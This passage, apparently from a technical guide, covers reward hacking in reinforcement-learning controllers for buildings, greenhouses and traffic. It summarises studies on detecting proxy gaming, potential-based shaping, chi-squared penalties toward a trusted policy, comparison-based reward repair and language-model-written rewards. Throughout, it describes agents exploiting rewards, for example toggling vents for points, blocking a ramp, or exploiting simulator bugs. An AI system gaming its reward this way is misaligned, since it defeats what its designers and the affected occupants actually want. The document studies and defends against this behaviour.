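The work has since changed its name and method. In *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*, Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2026) describe a test that makes controlled changes and checks whether a high score depends on something exploitable, such as a bug in the physics. They report the same 78.4% and 81.7% on the same number of labelled episodes. A match to a tenth of a percentage point between two different methods would be surprising, so a designer should treat the figures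 as provisional until another team reproduces them.

A designer can easily stress-test a trained policy by rerunning it with a shorter simulation time step, or with the thermostat moved a metre to the left. Neither change should affect the score much if the controller heats the whole room. If the score drops sharply, the agent was probably exploiting a numerical error or heating only the air around the thermostat.

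### Symptoms, causes and checks

| Symptom | Likely causes | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The agent leaves the equipment off | Resource charge too high, or training got stuck | Score a working controller on the agent's reward |
| It uses more energy than the old controller for the same comfort | Energy charge too low, or poor learning | Score both controllers on the agent's reward |
| The reward improves while complaints or bills rise | Proxy objective, missing cost, or shaping | Compare each logged term with meters and complaints |
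| A device runs at odd hours | Unpriced action, or one device replacing another | Plot its use by hour and weather, and fit a small decision tree |
| The agent takes a rare but serious risk | Failure penalty too small | Calculate the break-even probability |
| Predictions stay the same when a setting changes | The training records hardly varied that setting | Change one action at a time and compare with engineers' expectations |
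| The old controller takes actions that the agent may not | Limits stricter than normal practice | Review the largest disagreements with operators |
| Removing a reward term changes nothing | Redundant term, a term that is always zero, or too few runs | Check how often the term is active, then repeat the runs |
| A small change to the simulator ruins the score | Exploited simulator error or sensor position | Vary the time step and sensor position separately |
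| Near-perfect scores appear almost at once | Bug in the simulator or reward program | Replay the best run and check its forces, temperatures and energy use by hand |

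## Repairing a reward that has been exploited

When a test or log reveals an exploit, the usual repair is to add a penalty for it and retrain. This is sometimes enough, but every added term gives the agent something new to exploit and may leave the original fault in place.

Suppose a greenhouse agent leaves the vents open on cold nights because the reward's penalty for heat use is too small. The designer adds 1 point for each time the agent closes the vents. With five-minute steps, the agent can now open and close them six times an hour and earn 6 points an hour. The designer then adds a penalty for moving the vents, and the agent stops opening them even when the crop needs air. Neither new term corrects the original fault, because the penalty for heat use is still too small.

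### Rewards fitted to one learner

Designers who repair a reward by trial and error usually stop when one agent, trained with one algorithm, behaves well. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a reward that suits one training set-up also suits another.

The test world is a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it is not thirsty, and at each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. The true objective is the number of steps, out of 200, on which it is not hungry. A reward function consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

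The researchers trained agents on many such rewards, ranked the rewards by the true objective, then changed one part of the set-up and ranked them again. A rank correlation of 1 would mean the order stayed the same, and 0 would mean the two orders were unrelated.

| What changed | Rewards tested | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Discount factor: 0.99, 0.8 or 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.04 to 0.12 |
| Learning rate: 0.05 or 0.25 | 5,196 | 0.11 |
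| Algorithm: six pairings of four algorithms | 107 | −0.08 to 0.25 |

Under one reward, the agent stayed fed for about 232,000 of a million training steps when trained with the DDQN algorithm, but for only 107 steps with A2C.

These correlations probably overstate the problem for a finished controller. The ranking covers all of training, so a reward that the agent learns from slowly ranks low even if the agent eventually behaves well. Changing the discount factor also changes which behaviour earns the highest return, so some of the reordering is not caused by the learner. The comparison of algorithms avoids this second difficulty. In that comparison, the best reward for both PPO and A2C was one point for every step without hunger.

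### Experts who score moments

In a second study, Booth and colleagues gave 30 people an hour each to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings for the same task. All had research experience with reinforcement learning or had passed an in-depth course on it, and 17 were PhD students. They tried 4.1 different rewards on average. Every available algorithm could learn from the plain objective, but 97% of participants added shaping.

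Sixteen of the 30 people submitted a reward whose best policy was wrong when the food and water were in opposite corners. Of the 22 who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least in the easier layouts, 15 had rejected a reward that did much better than the one they submitted with at least one of three standard algorithms. The researchers counted these 15 as having overfitted. The test did not account for each person's own choice of algorithm, so some may have picked the best reward for their own set-up.

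The most common mistake, made by 83% of the participants, was to score each moment separately. One participant gave the agent −1 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and 1 for being neither. The best policy under this reward is to stay at the water and keep drinking, even though each number looks reasonable. The agent collects 0.3 at most steps there, while going to eat risks a long walk back at −1 per step. Only 30% of the participants remarked on how rewards add up over time.

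The same mistake is easy to make in a building. Suppose an agent earns 1 point per five-minute step when a meeting room is comfortable and 0.3 when it is slightly cool, and loses 1 point per step during the six steps the boiler takes to warm the room. The agent detects a meeting only when people arrive. For a one-hour meeting, leaving the room cool earns $12 \times 0.3 = 3.6$ points, while heating it earns $-6 + 6 = 0$. Heating earns more only if the meeting lasts longer than about 86 minutes. A designer can find this problem before training by adding up the points for a whole meeting.

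### Shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged

Shaping does not have to distort the objective. Ng, Harada and Russell showed in 1999 that a designer can add guidance without changing which policy is best. In *potential-based shaping*, the designer gives every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, and adds

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

to the reward whenever the plant moves from state $s$ to state $s'$. Over an episode of $T$ steps, the additions sum to

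$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\bigl[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\bigr] = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

Every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. If the designer sets the potential of the final state to zero, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains. The agent cannot affect its starting state, so shaping shifts every policy's return from that state by the same amount and does not change how the policies rank.

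Suppose the greenhouse has a potential of 1 when the vents are closed and 0 when they are open, with $\gamma = 0.99$. Closing the vents adds 0.99 to the reward. Opening them one step later subtracts 1, which discounting reduces to 0.99, so the agent gains nothing by repeatedly closing and opening them. It still gets an immediate signal for closing the vents, so it doesn't have to learn from a heating charge that builds up over the night.

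Potential-based shaping cannot repair a wrong objective, because it leaves the optimal policy unchanged. If the reward penalizes heat use so lightly that the best policy leaves the vents open, that policy will still be best after shaping. In the traffic simulator, no choice of potential would make merging better than blocking the ramp under a reward for average speed. Good shaping might even help the agent learn to block the ramp sooner.

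### Staying close to a trusted controller

If the designer can't write a better reward, another option is to limit how far the agent may depart from a controller that people already trust. Laidlaw and colleagues derive such a method from their definition of reward hacking, which judges the agent against a trusted *base policy*. The proxy reward $\tilde R$ has a positive correlation $r$ with the true reward over the states and actions that the base policy visits. The correlation tends to fail in situations that the base policy rarely or never reaches, such as cars stopped indefinitely on a ramp, so the method penalises the agent for going there:

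$$\text{maximise}\quad J(\pi,\tilde R) - \lambda\sqrt{\chi^2(\mu_\pi\,\|\,\mu_{\text{base}})}, \qquad \chi^2 = \sum_{s,a}\frac{\mu_\pi(s,a)^2}{\mu_{\text{base}}(s,a)} - 1$$

Here $J$ is the expected return, scaled to an average per step, and $\mu_\pi(s,a)$ is the share of steps in which policy $\pi$ takes action $a$ in state $s$, with later steps weighted less.

Suppose the old controller leaves a room below 17 °C 0.1% of the time, and that we ignore every other difference between its policy and the agent's. If the agent leaves the room below 17 °C 0.2% of the time, $\chi^2$ is 0.001 and the penalty is $0.03\lambda$. If it does so 10% of the time, $\chi^2$ is 9.8 and the penalty is $3.1\lambda$.

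Chatbot developers already use a related penalty, the KL divergence between the actions that the two policies would choose in the same situation. This penalty can miss slow drift, such as the small insulin reductions that added up in the glucose simulator. Comparing the states that the policies visit detects this drift. The $\chi^2$ measure also rises much faster than the KL divergence when the agent spends time in situations that were rare under the base policy.

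The theory suggests $\lambda = \sigma\sqrt{1-r^2}$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the proxy reward under the base policy. A better proxy therefore needs a weaker penalty. In a complex plant, the program can't calculate the shares of time exactly, so it trains a second network to distinguish the agent's states and actions from the base policy's and uses that network's output to estimate the ratio.

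The table shows the true reward in the five test settings, where higher is better. Traffic and glucose scores are in thousands.

| Setting | Base policy | Proxy, no penalty | KL on actions | χ² on states and actions | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Epidemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
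| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | Not tested |
| Tomato watering | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

For the chatbot, comparing states is equivalent to comparing actions, so the two penalties differ only in their choice of divergence. Both prevented the collapse in every setting, except that the action penalty led to a slight loss in the glucose task. However, Laidlaw and colleagues used the true reward to choose the best penalty strength for each method. A designer who cannot measure that reward will have to guess the strength or test a few controllers with the building's occupants.

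A penalty for departing from a reference policy limits how much the agent can improve when that policy is poor. In the traffic and glucose tasks, the $\chi^2$ penalty recovered about 85% of the gap between the reference policy and an agent trained on the true reward. In the epidemic task it recovered only 11%. A weaker penalty would let the agent improve further but would also make the proxy easier to exploit. In a chiller plant, BCOOLER achieved a real saving by making the condenser water colder than the old controller did, and a strong penalty could have prevented this.

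### Correcting a reward from comparisons

Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, change the reward itself. Their method, PBRR, keeps the designer's proxy and learns a correction $g$:

$$r_{\text{new}} = r_{\text{proxy}} + g$$

Each round has four steps:

1. Train an agent on the current reward.
2. Record runs of this agent and of a reference policy, such as the old controller.
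3. Ask which run is better in each pair, one from the agent and one from the reference.
4. Fit $g$ to all the answers so far, then start again.

The fit keeps $g$ near zero for pairs that the proxy already ranks correctly. Suppose instead that the proxy gives the agent's week 90 points and the old controller's week 70, but the manager prefers the old controller's week. To correct the ranking, the program could add more than 20 points to the old controller's week or subtract more than 20 from the agent's. PBRR favours subtraction because adding points would also reward whatever the old controller did badly. In tests without this bias toward subtraction, the method learned less reliably and ended with worse policies.

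In the experiments, the program generated the answers from the true reward, with some random errors, and no people took part. Each round used 361 comparisons in the traffic and tomato settings, 1,521 for glucose and 6,241 for the epidemic. At 30 seconds per comparison, a person would need about three hours per round for 361 comparisons and 52 hours for 6,241. But the 361 pairs come from 38 runs, so a manager could supply much the same information with less work by ranking the runs.

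PBRR outperformed the reference policy in all four settings. After two rounds, it also outperformed every alternative except in traffic, where it matched a method that learns the whole reward from comparisons. Learning a reward from scratch can produce one that the agent exploits. In the tomato world, better runs visited more tomatoes, so that method learned to reward standing on a tomato's square. The agent then stayed on one square, although the true reward counted only the first visit.

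The reference can be much weaker here than in the method of Laidlaw and colleagues. Even a randomly initialised policy worked about as well, since the comparisons only need a useful contrast with the agent's behaviour. But the method has failed in other ways:

- With glucose, training an agent on the repaired reward for much longer than during the repair eventually made the results worse.
- With a random starting reward, PBRR did not reach near-optimal performance in the tomato world.
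- Doubling the noise in the answers also reduced performance there. A comparison that the simulated judge had got right 90% of the time was then right only 75% of the time.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove that the agent will do at least as well as the reference once its behaviour stops changing, but they assume error-free comparisons of every possible pair of runs. Collecting the runs on a real plant would also mean letting the faulty agent operate the equipment, so the repair should be done in a simulator.

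### Comparing imagined runs

*Specifying Reward Functions for RL without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) presents EARS, a method that specifies a reward without running the plant. One language model plays a stakeholder and another plays a facilitator. They use a description of the task and its sensors to agree on a few quantities that matter, and they write code to calculate each one, with a plausible range for its total over a run.

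The program then generates pairs of runs by choosing totals within those ranges, with the two runs in a pair differing in at most two quantities. For a building, one imagined week might use 900 kWh with two cold hours and another 700 kWh with six. A judge picks the better run, and the program adjusts the weights. It chooses the pairs whose ranking varies most across the weights still under consideration. A facility manager may find such questions easier than choosing a weight, though some imagined weeks will be physically impossible.

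The judge was again a program. In some experiments it used the true reward to answer 1,000 or 2,000 comparisons. In others, it was a language model that had read a description of the goals. Nobody has yet tested whether people can judge imagined runs reliably.

The researchers scored each reward by how closely its ranking of 500 simulated runs matched the true ranking, with 1 as a perfect match. For the glucose task that prioritised health, EARS with a language model as judge scored 0.85, while directly prompting a language model to write the reward from the same description scored 0.27. EARS gained little where direct prompting already worked, scoring 0.95 against 0.94 when the traffic goal was only high average speed. When the traffic goal also included safe distances, EARS did worse than direct prompting with the ordinary description, and it scored only 0.20 with a much more detailed one.

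A high score does not show that a reward is safe to train on. The 500 runs came from agents trained on the true reward, so they probably included few of the exploits that an agent trained on the new reward might discover. The experiments did not include training agents on the finished rewards.

### Rewards written by language models

*Eureka* (2023) automates trial and error in reward design. It gives a language model the task description and the simulator's code, and the model writes several reward functions. Eureka trains an agent on each one and scores the agent with a separate *fitness function* that measures success at the task. It then gives the best reward function and its results back to the model for another attempt.

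The fitness function therefore determines which reward terms survive. Suppose one reward includes an energy penalty and produces a robot that succeeds 95% of the time using 100 J, while another has no penalty and produces 97% success using 300 J. If fitness measures only success, the program keeps the second reward. If fitness is the success rate minus 0.0005 per joule, the rewards score 0.90 and 0.82, and the program keeps the first. A designer who uses such a system has to include resource use in the fitness function as well as the prompt.

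Recent systems still start from a narrow instruction. *RF-Agent* (2026) describes the basic prompts common to these methods. The first tells the model to write rewards that solve tasks as effectively as possible, and *MLREF* (2026) uses nearly the same words. The *RF-Agent* prompt does not mention energy, wear or safety. A model might add terms for these anyway, especially if motor torque is among the simulator variables it is shown, but no one seems to have published a count of how often this happens.

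*DrEureka* (2024) trained policies for real robots using rewards written by a language model. In one prompt, the researchers told the model to "prioritize safety, robustness, and feasibility over performance" because the policy would run on a physical robot. In another, they asked for a steady torso and smooth movement, which led to natural gaits. For a robot balancing on a ball, they also supplied a number to set the scale of the torque term, because the model could not work out typical torques from the code. The project's web page, *Language Model Guided Sim-To-Real Transfer*, lists the safety instruction as an input alongside the task and the simulator's code.

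Describing the objective in detail does not guarantee that a language model will write a good reward. In the EARS experiments, Gemini 3 received a very detailed description of the glucose objective, including how to weigh an increase in insulin against an increase in health risk. The reward it wrote scored 0.21, about the same as the 0.16 for the reward it wrote without a description. A designer should test a generated reward on invented days, just like a handwritten one.

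### Choosing a repair

The designer should first use the current reward to score recordings of the exploit and the intended behaviour. If the intended behaviour scores higher, the objective can stay as it is, and potential-based shaping or a different training method may be enough. If the exploit scores higher, the repair depends on the cause.

| What the designer finds | Repair | What to check next |
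|---|---|---|
| A resource or device costs the owner more than the reward charges | Reprice it from the bill or the replacement cost | Useful operation still earns more than doing nothing |
| The task does not need the device, or the simulator models it badly | Remove the action or narrow its range | No other device can produce the same effect |
| One violation does lasting harm, or a licence or warranty sets the number | Add a limit | At least one action is always permitted |
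| The reading improves but the room, crop or journey does not | Move, add or replace the sensor | The recorded exploit now scores badly |
| People can tell good runs from bad but cannot write down the difference | Gather comparisons and learn a correction | The new reward agrees with comparisons left out of the fit |

Keeping the new controller close to the old one can contain an exploit while the designer looks for its cause, provided that the old controller performs acceptably. Laidlaw and colleagues point out that adding limits moves the difficulty from designing a reward to choosing the limits.

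After repairing the reward, the designer should rescore the recordings of every earlier exploit, since a new term can make an old exploit earn a high reward again. Training with a second algorithm will show whether the repair works only for the original algorithm.

The first row of the table applies to the greenhouse vents. Once the reward subtracts the grower's actual heating cost, the designer can delete the bonus for closing the vents. The penalty for moving them should stay only if it reflects real wear on the motors.
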